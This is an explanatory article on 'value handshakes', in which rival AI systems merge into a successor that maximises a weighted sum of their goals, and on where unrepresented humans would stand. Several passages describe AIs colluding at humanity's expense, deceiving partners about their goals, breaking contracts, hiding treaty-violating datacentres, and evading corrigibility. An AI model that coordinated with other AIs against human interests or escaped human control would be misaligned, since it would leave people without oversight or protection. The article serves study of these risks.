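# Merged utility functions among AI systems and the weight given to unrepresented humans

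## Why rival AI systems might merge instead of fighting

Some people who write about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a world with several very capable AI systems whose goals conflict. Such systems might settle the conflict without a war by merging. In a merger, two or more AIs hand their resources to a single new AI, the successor, which pursues a combination of their goals weighted by each AI's bargaining strength. This kind of merger, or a comparable settlement, is popularly called a value handshake.

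Nobody has built AIs that merge in this way, and much of the discussion took place in blog posts, forum threads and emails. The underlying reasoning is older and better established. It comes from decision theory, which studies how to choose well under uncertainty, and from political science research on why states go to war. A merged successor would control everything its makers had controlled, which might be most of what exists. Human welfare would then depend on whether the successor's combined goals gave humans any weight.

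### Goals as numbers

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that one can describe an agent as choosing whatever has the highest expected number. The expected number is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker gives 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

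The sizes of the numbers matter, not just their order. If the walker's numbers were 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would now be the better choice, at 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every number by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a decision. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether one agent's 10 is as much as another's 10, so anyone adding two utility functions must first choose a common scale. A weight, the number that multiplies one side's utility in the sum, has no meaning until then.

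A common and deliberately silly example is an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. It chooses the available action with the highest expected number of paperclips. Saying that it "wants" paperclips describes only this pattern in its choices and implies nothing about inner experience.

### What a war would cost

In *The Hour I First Believed*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) gives the best-known illustration of a merger. He imagines that humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, that aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and that the two meet somewhere in between. Their goals directly conflict, since metal used for a paperclip cannot also be used for a thumbtack. Alexander still gives several reasons for both to avoid a war. Either might lose and be destroyed. Both would spend resources on weapons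 that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third AI could defeat it, and the loser might do something terrible before it was destroyed, up to destroying the universe.

The political scientist James Fearon had worked out the general form of this argument for states in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). In his example, two sides bargain over $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives one side between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. The costs of war create this range, even when the two sides want exactly opposite things.

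Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war with the thumbtack AI, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the resources at stake by fighting. The paperclip AI then expects 50 per cent of the resources from war and the thumbtack AI expects 30 per cent. These two figures are the disagreement point, meaning what each side expects if they reach no agreement. Both sides prefer any division that gives the paperclip AI between 50 and 70 per cent to war. In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and the two sides would lose the equivalent of fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the resources by fighting, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

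Wars still happen, and Fearon's article is mostly about why. He finds two explanations convincing for fully rational sides. The first is private information. If each side is sure it will win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can believe the other. The second is commitment. Two sides may fail to reach a deal they both prefer now because one of them would have an incentive to break it later. Fearon also considers indivisible prizes, such as a throne, but is less persuaded by this explanation because side payments or a lottery can usually create a compromise.

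Greater intelligence does not automatically remove these obstacles. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's puzzle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and argues that such systems might still end up in conflicts that are costly by their own standards. Alexander's essay assumes away the information problem. His superintelligences predict so well that both know beforehand who would win, which makes fighting "redundant and kind of stupid". He also assumes trust, offering the merger to "superintelligences that trusted each other". The argument for merging instead of signing an ordinary treaty depends largely on what it takes to establish that trust.

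### Dividing, trading and merging

AIs that agree not to fight could divide the available resources, with each taking a share that reflects its strength and using it as it likes. This is simple but wasteful when some resources suit one goal better than the other. Suppose one region could yield 10 units of paperclips or 4 of thumbtacks, and another of equal size could yield 4 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI each get half of each region, each makes 5 + 2 = 7 units of its product. If the first region were used only for paperclips and the second only for thumbtacks, there would be 10 units of each.

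Trade can close that gap. The two AIs stay separate and swap land, materials or services until neither can gain without a loss to the other, which economists call a Pareto-optimal state. But they have to find the swaps, negotiate the terms and make sure each side delivers, and they have to keep doing this for as long as circumstances change.

A merged successor would have no one to bargain with. If its utility function were simply paperclips plus thumbtacks, it would put each region to its best use, because that gives the highest total. It would also present what Alexander calls "a completely unified front" to any third party that threatened it. Once both AIs have handed everything over, neither can break the deal, so all that remains of the commitment problem that worries Fearon is whether the successor really has the agreed goals at the time of the handover.

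Caspar Oesterheld, who writes about cooperation between civilisations too far apart to meet, reaches a similar formula without any physical merger. He argues that cooperators get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. The merged successor then directly carries out what ideal traders would do anyway, so its advantage over trade has to come from reaching the same outcome with less waste.

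### Dai's email and Alexander's essay

The idea began with that comparison of costs, in a short message that the computer engineer Wei Dai sent on 16 July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the far future. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) considers two present-day companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have higher agency costs, the losses a firm suffers when managers and staff serve their own interests instead of the owners'. Real companies have to choose between the two kinds of overhead, and trading is cheaper for some.

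Dai thought two AIs could build a third that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests, so agency costs would not recur. The original AIs would need to check it only once, while building it, which Dai supposed would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He therefore guessed that, in the long run, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, whose goal would be a weighted average of all the original goals.

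Dai also considered minds that cannot merge in this way but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function, provided they have some means of enforcing and verifying the change, such as a trusted third party. He noted that the process might stop when only two blocs remained, because there would be no third party left to oversee an agreement between them.

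The message is a few paragraphs long, and Dai hedged its conclusion. He argues the case for two AIs and extends it to a whole society in a single sentence, without asking whether a hundred parties could agree on weights as readily as two. The analogy also depends on the new AI being easy to verify and faithful once built; otherwise agency costs return. By September 2008, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai had also described pairs of AIs in which at least one would refuse to merge into an agent maximising a weighted average.

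Alexander named the idea "values handshakes" in an essay published on April Fools' Day 2018, which uses them as one of five ingredients in a half-joking argument for the existence of God. In his example, a paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against a thumbtack AI, and both know it. They might instead rewrite themselves into a "child superintelligence" that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander is loose about what sets the proportions, writing that the parents' values count "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". He also treats the 60-40 mix of products as the obvious result, but weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two utility functions need not produce it, since making only paperclips may give the highest weighted total.

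The term "value handshake" caught on and came to cover more than merging. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it in its wiki by quoting Alexander's passage. AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* also applies it to division. In that entry, AIs with incompatible utility functions split the universe into chunks according to their military strength, while AIs with compatible functions can merge. The distinction is less clear than the entry suggests, because the two AIs in Alexander's example merge even though they compete for the same matter.

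Dai's guess that everything ends in one agent is also open to dispute. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge contrasts a singleton with a lasting society of many AIs that trade peacefully under human law and property rights. He also distinguishes an oligopoly, in which a few AIs compete in a "semi-stable equilibrium", from a world of almost countless AIs. If Dai is right, the oligopoly would be a stage on the way to a singleton that the AIs form by consent. Who gets what would then depend, as Millidge says of singletons, only on the goal programmed in at the moment of creation, which in a merger is the weighted sum.

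### Where people could stand

With two AIs, A and B, the successor's utility function is *w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>, where each *U* is one AI's utility function and each *w* is its weight. Human interests could enter this sum in different ways, or not at all:

- People could be parties. A party is an agent whose consent the merger needs and who helps to set its terms. The sum would then have a third term, with a weight of its own for a human utility function.
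- An AI could represent them. An aligned AI pursues the interests of the people its makers meant it to serve. If B is such an AI, B is the party, and those people's interests are what *U*<sub>B</sub> measures.
- Some party could have a slight concern for them. No AI in the negotiation serves people, but A, say, happens to care a little about what becomes of them. Human interests are then a small part of *U*<sub>A</sub>, next to the paperclips.
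- They could be absent. They are not parties, and no party is trying to advance their interests. These are the unrepresented humans, and no term in the sum refers to them.

An AI that faithfully served one government or company would represent its owners, but everyone else might still be unrepresented.

Whether humans could be parties to a merger depends on whether anybody needs their agreement. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes two hopeful views. On one, which draws on the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, humans keep their bargaining power because AI goes on depending on what they supply. On the other, held by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, humans stay in charge however capable AI becomes, because they set its goals. The paper itself uses bargaining theory to argue that mutualism between humans and AI is unstable when their capabilities are very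 unequal. Alexander assumed something similar in passing, since the mortals in his essay cannot do a values handshake "in the full sense".

AISafety.info suggests that if at least one of the AIs on Earth is aligned with humans, the resulting merger could leave humanity in an acceptable situation. If none is aligned, the same entry warns, the AIs could cooperate at humanity's expense. This could undermine one proposal for keeping AI safe, in which several unaligned systems hold each other in check so that none becomes too powerful, because AIs that can merge have no need to keep checking each other.

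The economist Robin Hanson has argued that even people without an AI of their own could be all right. He compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care that the locals respect property rights. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, people could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs that can merge their utility functions have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that they use with humans.

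## How a merger would be carried out, and what it requires of the AI systems

Dai's reply to Hanson holds only if AIs can merge. Dai, in his 2008 email, and Alexander, in his essay, describe only briefly how AIs would do this, but the procedure they have in mind can be summarized in five steps.

1. The AIs agree on the goal that the successor will have.
2. They design the successor together.
3. Each checks that the design, and the machine they build from it, will pursue the agreed goal.
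4. They hand over everything they control to it.
5. The original AIs shut down, or at least keep nothing with which they could act on their own.

The AIs may disagree about facts, so besides the weights and a common scale for the utilities, they have to agree on the beliefs the successor will act on. In a note at the end of his email, Dai specified that the successor would combine the original AIs' prior probabilities (how likely each thought things were before seeing the evidence) as well as their utility functions.

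The order of the steps protects both AIs. Until the handover, either one can leave the talks with everything it had at the start. Once the originals have shut down, neither can go back on the deal. The handover is the dangerous part, because for a while each AI has given something up without being sure that the other will.

### Why a new AI is easier to check than an old one

Dai gave no argument for his view that a new AI would be easier to check than an existing one, but it isn't hard to supply one.

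Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI only exchanged promises, along with copies of their programs. The paperclip AI would have to verify that the program it received is the one running the thumbtack AI's factories, and that no copy with different instructions is running elsewhere. It would also have to check that no rarely used part of the program leads to betrayal years later. The thumbtack AI may never have had a structure that makes such checks easy, and it may have reasons to hide things. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reviews the history of contests between programs that read each other, and calls formally verifying a program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice".

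When the two builders make a new AI, they can rule out any design they don't know how to verify, and both can watch the assembly. The new AI controls nothing yet, so they can scrap it and start again if it fails a check.

This reasoning fits best if the successor's goal is a readable part of its program. Today's leading AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical parameters that are set by a training procedure, not written by developers. Dai's point therefore holds in a weaker form for them. Two AIs that trained a successor together would know exactly which system they had, because both had watched every step, but they might still not know what goal it had learned. That would depend on how well they understood the way training produces goals.

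### Replacing the chips in stages

The most concrete account of the handover is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction with technical notes. In the story, American and Chinese superintelligences end an arms race by replacing themselves with one "consensus" successor, a deal that turns out to serve the AIs and not the humans. One of the notes explains the mechanism and treats it as something that governments with well-behaved AIs could use too.

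Each country swaps the chips that run its old AI for chips that run the new one, and monitors the other's progress. According to the note, this removes the need for trust or goodwill, because a side that defected when the replacement was 30 per cent complete would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure.

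The table shows how the incentive changes along the way, assuming that fighting strength is proportional to the chips an AI runs on and that both sides replace their chips at the same pace. It compares the defector's share of all the chips with the share opposing it.

| Chips replaced so far | Equal sides, one defects | 60–40 split, the stronger side defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 against 50 | 60 against 40 |
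| 10% | 45 against 55 | 54 against 46 |
| 30% | 35 against 65 | 42 against 58 |
| 50% | 25 against 75 | 30 against 70 |

With a 60–40 split, the stronger side keeps its advantage until about a sixth of the chips have been replaced. Even during that period, its position is weaker than it was at the start, so an AI that preferred the merger to war then has no new reason to fight. These figures don't account for surprise, though. A side that prepared a first strike while its rival was replacing chips could do better than its share suggests.

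Secret cheating is harder to deal with than open defection. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that both sides could easily hide datacentres running AIs that violate the treaty. They respond that once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new AI, the treaty requires that AI to find and expose the country's hidden sites.

Another of their notes, on verifying an agreement between the United States and China, describes the hardware. Each country would register its most advanced chips with the other. A sealed box would hold each chip and a device that reports what the chip is computing. The rival country would help design the boxes, supervise their installation and send inspectors to look for tampering. The aim is to enforce limits on AI development, but such a device could presumably also show which AI a chip is running. The same note estimates that a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the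 former computing power could do research about 5 per cent as fast. That would matter little at first, but a long freeze would favour whichever side was better at smuggling.

The scheme depends on the successor keeping to the treaty even when one of its makers turns against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that designing such an AI was impossible when they wrote. They expect it to be easy once someone can align superintelligences, because anyone who can make an AI follow a written specification can make it follow a treaty.

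### Whether AIs have goals that they could merge

A merger like the one Dai described in 2008 starts from the AIs' utility functions, but an AI might not have one in a form it could use in the negotiation. This was the main objection to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, the 2019 post in which Dai answered Hanson. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo accepted that a sufficiently advanced AI might behave as if it maximised a utility function, but said the function could be encoded in a neural network in a way that is hard to formalise. The reviewer who summarised the post for Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter agreed, and thought the assumption of explicit utility functions was the argument's biggest weakness.

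Dai had expected this, and gave three replies over the years.

He argued to Ngo that the AIs would not need to write their goals down, only to isolate the parts of their networks that encode them. The successor could then contain both parts. For any possible future, each part would output a number, and the successor would multiply the numbers by the agreed weights and add them. Dai conceded that the AIs would probably have to look inside the parts to settle the weights. This is presumably because of the problem of scale, since an AI that could quietly multiply all its outputs by ten would get ten times the influence over the successor.

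Dai's second reply addressed the possibility that an AI's goals are too tangled up with the rest of its network for anyone to separate them out. He saw no reason why there couldn't be other AIs, nearly as intelligent, whose goals do separate cleanly. He argued that those AIs could merge with each other and would outcompete the ones that could not. But being able to merge brings no advantage until there is a second AI to merge with, so his argument also requires that the separable AIs have not fallen too far behind by then.

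In his third reply, in a later discussion of the same question, Dai dropped utility functions altogether. He suggested that AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, in whatever form they have values. The closest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together, though he had earlier noted a large difference. People hand their resources to their children as late as possible, while merging AIs would hand theirs to the successor as early as possible. Another commenter pointed out that noble families used to arrange marriages for much the same purpose as a merger. Dai also expected AIs that improve themselves to end up with explicit, stable values anyway, because such values are harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift. He thought AIs with simple values, like the paperclip maker, would find all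 of this easier, which he called bad news.

The third reply is the hardest to refute, since any two agents able to negotiate can look for a compromise. But without utility functions, the successor has no formula to maximise, so there is no guarantee that the compromise captures all the available gains. The merger in *AI 2027* is of this type. The American AI that merges has the mission of making the world safe for its predecessor, whose goals were "a complicated kludgy mess".

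Developers routinely "merge" AI models by combining their parameters directly, and this other meaning of the word can make a merger of utility functions look closer than it is. In a forum argument about whether present AIs can merge, one side cited this practice as evidence that they can. The other side doubted that combining parameters reliably produces a single agent that pursues both AIs' values.

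### Hanson's doubt

Hanson also replied to the 2019 post. He found the claim that AIs would be vastly better at coordination "implausible on its face" and said he would remain sceptical until he heard good arguments. Dai quoted an earlier remark by Hanson that even agents whose values match perfectly may coordinate poorly, because many other things affect coordination.

Dai found that puzzling because he thought most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values. One example is the agency costs he had written about in 2008, which increase as a company grows.

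Dai added an argument that doesn't depend on merging. The designers of AIs, or the competition between them, will explore a far larger range of possible minds than biological evolution has. Some minds in that range must coordinate much better than humans, and since coordination is a great advantage, designers and competition will favour them. Dai allowed that coordination might have to be sacrificed for something else of value. The newsletter's reviewer objected that evolution does not simply favour cooperation, because an organism that benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating itself does even better. Dai answered that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism for making it mutual.

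The argument from the range of possible minds gives a good reason to think that excellent coordinators are possible, but it doesn't show whether they would appear before one AI, or one group of humans, had already won. Hanson asked for a specific reason to expect that they would. Dai's reason is the merger, so his case depends on whether the merger would work.

Ngo thought AIs might find coordination harder than humans do. Humans have bodies, so they can't easily hide from a government, and others can easily punish them for cheating. A program that can copy itself to any computer might break an agreement and disappear. AIs could also differ from each other much more than people do, in their goals and in how they think, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

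### Giving the successor the right goal

Even if both AIs can identify their goals, they still have to build a successor that has the agreed mixture of them. This is the same alignment problem that humans face with AI.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes why it is hard for an agent to build a successor that will pursue its goals, even if the agent can decide exactly what the successor looks like. The successor may be much more intelligent than its maker, and will have to act in situations that its maker could not understand. An agent, human or AI, may not fully know its own goals, so the successor might have to respect goals that it can see are inconsistent. These difficulties can arise even if the successor is not malicious. The paper compares the problem to royal succession, and to setting up an organisation that has to keep to its purpose over time.

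Two AIs could make a merger easier by building a successor no cleverer than themselves. That puts off the difficulty of building a cleverer system until the successor wants to improve itself, but by then it would be a single agent with a single goal and no rival to worry about. Merging also adds a difficulty, because an error in the successor's goal may favour one parent, and the other cannot easily tell whether the error was deliberate.

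### Reading a rival's mind

The case for mutual inspection starts from a difference between AIs and people. Another commenter under Dai's 2019 post wrote that an AI can expose its source code and an exact memory, whereas a human can offer only stories and a faulty memory. A reply in the thread objected that an AI that trusts others to show their true code is easy to exploit, and that an AI that always shows its own code might be too.

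One sceptic on LessWrong doubted that AIs could learn much by reading each other's code, comparing it to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. An AI might instead run a copy of its rival in various situations and watch what it does, but the sceptic expected AIs to find it as hard as humans do to contain such a copy safely.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers how competition would affect AIs whose goals others can partly observe. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence.) Such AIs might converge on nearly the same utility function, one that makes others treat them well. But as each AI gets smarter, its partners expect it to find better ways to betray them, so it uses much of its new resources to change its utility function so that they believe it is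 trustworthy, "falsely or not". If that is right, greater intelligence improves both inspection and deception, and inspection is not guaranteed to stay ahead.

Game theorists have worked out what inspection could achieve if it were perfect. Their standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both get 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other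 player's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This arrangement is fragile, because a trivial rewording of the code destroys the cooperation. Later work used proofs instead of comparing texts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes one such program, FairBot, which cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The paper also proposes a practical substitute for proofs, in which language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) approximately interpret the other side's code. In experiments with formal programs, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that even partial transparency increases cooperation, and that cooperation rises further the more each program can learn about the other.

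Practice lagged well behind the theory for years. Glass recounts a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse it went so badly that the top three finishers ignored the opponent's code and played at random.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can read code well enough to change this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested only how well models understand code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to predict, from the source code, whether each would cooperate for all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing names, and 84 per cent of the time after they scrambled every name. Today's models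 are considerably stronger, so they would probably do at least this well.

The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds per run. In each round, the models saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then submitted new programs, which played ten turns of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. The researchers told some models simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive wherever it helped.

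The cooperative models lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. More surprisingly, the programs read their opponent's code much less after the first round. The models instead studied the opponent between rounds and wrote programs that responded to its past behaviour. In the later rounds, only 9.9 per cent of their strategies showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In a simulation of long-run competition between the three types, the pure score-maximisers took over completely in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable.

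In 2026, Glass wrote nine strategies as short documents in plain English instead of code. In each round one player, the dictator, has 60 units and decides, after seeing the other player's document, whether to share them equally or keep them. For each of the 81 pairings, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with its conclusions in 97.5 per cent of cases, and Claude Fable 5 in 96.3 per cent.

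A strategy called Mirror, which shares with exactly those who would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. The pay-offs favour this kind of result because a share is worth about five times as much to the recipient as to the giver. When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule allows either both to share or both to take, so the judge model had to choose. It chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge and not to the strategies.

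This kind of cooperation doesn't come from language models being generally cooperative. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, whether or not they reason at length first. The comparison only suggests that transparency explains the difference, because the games and the models also differed.

These experiments are still a long way from a merger. The players read a short program or document written for the game, but not the language model that wrote it, which is where any goals would be. The experimenters also guaranteed that the displayed text determined the move, while AIs in a merger would have to verify this themselves, against a rival with good reason to mislead them. And no player gave up anything permanently. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the models could submit a completely new program in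 the next round. The experiments do make it more plausible that AIs could check a successor whose design is readable, but they don't make the other steps of a merger more plausible.

### Enforcing the deal during the handover

An example in the thread under Dai's post shows why agreement alone is not enough. Country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Both would rather settle the matter by rolling a ten-sided die with the same odds. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will go to war anyway when it loses the roll. B's total chance of being conquered would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B won't agree. B might give in peacefully in return for compensation, but A could take it back once it was in charge.

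Current language models are not reliable partners in smaller deals either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested how well language-model agents, systems that act on someone's behalf, negotiate and carry out contracts. They negotiated worse than a simple rule that makes steady concessions, and they broke contracts when it was convenient. They broke fewer contracts when their instructions forbade it or when they met the same partner repeatedly, but they often lost much of the benefit. The paper concludes that agents will need real incentives from institutions. This evidence concerns language models of 2026. Agents that can't be relied on to keep contracts have more to gain from merging, because a merger leaves no contract to keep.

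Software has some enforcement tools that people lack or find hard to use. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets agents draw up their own contracts, some of them as computer code, so that running the code settles what each side owes. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a mathematical study of how bargainers combine into larger groups, lists others that are already easy to use, such as collateral in escrow, bonds that an agent forfeits if it leaves, and agreements that a shared protocol carries out. These work between trading programs because something outside the deal holds the collateral or runs the protocol. Two AIs that together control most of the world have nothing outside the deal to rely on. Dai saw this difficulty in 2008 when he wondered who would act as the trusted third party for the last two blocs. Staged replacement is a possible answer, since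 the successor gradually becomes the enforcer as it takes over more of the chips.

Even an AI that met all these conditions might not be free to merge. Dai's 2019 post gives the example of a corrigible AI, which lets humans shut down or change both it and any successors it creates. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, because the other AI would be handing everything it has to a successor that outsiders could shut down or change. Dai expected the ability to merge to be important to an AI's competitiveness, so he counted this as a disadvantage of making AIs corrigible and a reason for pessimism about some approaches to AI safety. The obstacle would be smaller for two AIs that were corrigible in the same way, because their successor could remain under the same human control as both of them.

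## What an AI built on a weighted sum of goals would do

If two AIs overcome all of these obstacles and build a successor that gives their utility functions weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it will produce Alexander's 60–40 mix only if those functions have a particular shape. If both AIs have the simplest kind of goal, where each extra paperclip or thumbtack counts as much as the last, the successor will make only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would have done better to go to war.

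### Harsanyi's theorem

The main reason to think that a successor should add up its makers' goals is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, originally about ethics. Harsanyi first presented it in a 1955 article, developed it in a 1977 book, and used it as one of his main arguments for utilitarianism (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018, *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*).

The theorem is about a group of individuals and a decision-maker who chooses on their behalf. Harsanyi's decision-maker was an impartial moral observer. In a merger it is the successor, and the individuals are the AIs that build it. There are three premises:

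- Each individual chooses rationally between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.
- The decision-maker also chooses rationally between lotteries.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the decision-maker.

"Rationally" here means that the agent's preferences satisfy four standard axioms, which Hänni (2023) gives in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never run in a circle. If it ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good to it as the middle one. The fourth axiom, independence, is the one that critics of merged utility functions usually attack. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is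 better. An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

The conclusion is that the decision-maker's utility function *U*<sub>S</sub> must have the form

*U*<sub>S</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>m</sub>*U*<sub>m</sub>,

where *U*<sub>1</sub> to *U*<sub>m</sub> are the individuals' utility functions and the *c*s are fixed numbers. The constant *c*<sub>0</sub> never affects a choice, so the successor maximises a weighted sum.

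Hänni's proof represents each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each possible outcome. Suppose the successor's list is not a weighted sum of the makers' lists plus a constant. Then some small shift of probability between outcomes would leave every maker's expected utility unchanged but change the successor's. The makers would be indifferent to the shift and the successor would not, which contradicts the third premise. For example, a successor that preferred red paperclips to blue ones would violate this premise if neither of its makers cared about colour.

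These premises allow negative weights. A successor that maximised *minus* the sum of its makers' utilities would satisfy them, because it would be indifferent whenever all its makers were. Hänni shows that a slightly stronger third premise rules this out. It requires the decision-maker to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every individual does.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights or the common scale. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to an AI that serves all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) In a comment, the post's author accepted that there is no objective way to define an unbiased scale, so people could insist on one that favours them.

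Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that the economist Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi using the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. Their objection doesn't affect mergers much, because the AIs need their deal to be Pareto-optimal but not necessarily morally right.

### Why efficient policies maximise a weighted sum

Harsanyi assumed that the decision-maker is rational in the technical sense, but a geometric argument gives almost the same conclusion without that assumption. Critch and Russell (2017) prove this result in *Servant of Many Masters* for a machine that acts on behalf of two parties. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 LessWrong post, applies the same mathematics to one person with several conflicting values and credits the theorem to Stuart Armstrong.

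A policy is a complete rule for what the successor will do in every situation. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a chart, with the expected number of paperclips on the horizontal axis and the expected number of thumbtacks on the vertical axis. In the earlier example, each of the two regions yields 10 units of the product that suits it or 4 of the other. Using both regions for paperclips gives the point (14, 0), using both for thumbtacks gives (0, 14), and using each for the product that suits it gives (10, 10).

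The successor can also toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, specifies that this choice is made "once and for all", so the successor never switches afterwards. A fair coin that chooses between (14, 0) and (10, 10) gives an expected result of (12, 5). Coins with other odds give the other points on the line between the two, so the set of expected results the successor can reach is convex.

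The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper-right edge of this shape. Because the shape has no dents, you can lay a ruler against any point on that edge so that no part of the shape is above the ruler. The slope of the ruler gives the weights. Every point along the ruler has the same weighted sum, and points below it have lower sums, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than the one you chose. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum for some pair of weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with both weights above zero is Pareto-optimal, because a change that helped one party without hurting the other would raise the sum.

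In the example, the point (10, 10) is best for any weight on paperclips between about 0.29 and 0.71. Two AIs that merged at 60–40 would therefore build a successor that makes the same choice as one built by two AIs that merged at 50–50. At a weight of 5/7, or about 0.71, every point on the edge between (14, 0) and (10, 10) has the same weighted sum. If the AIs had agreed on (12, 5), which is on that edge, the weights alone would not lead the successor to choose it over the others.

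### Weights are not shares

This problem is worse when the two AIs compete for a single resource that suits both goals equally well. Let *a* be the share that goes to paperclips and *b* the share that goes to thumbtacks, with *a* + *b* = 1. If both utilities are linear, meaning that they grow in proportion to resources, the successor maximises 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*. Each unit of the resource adds 0.6 if it becomes paperclips and only 0.4 if it becomes thumbtacks, so the successor makes only paperclips. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would give the same result. At exactly 0.5 each, all divisions are equally good to the successor, and the slightest change in circumstances could lead it to devote the whole resource to one product.

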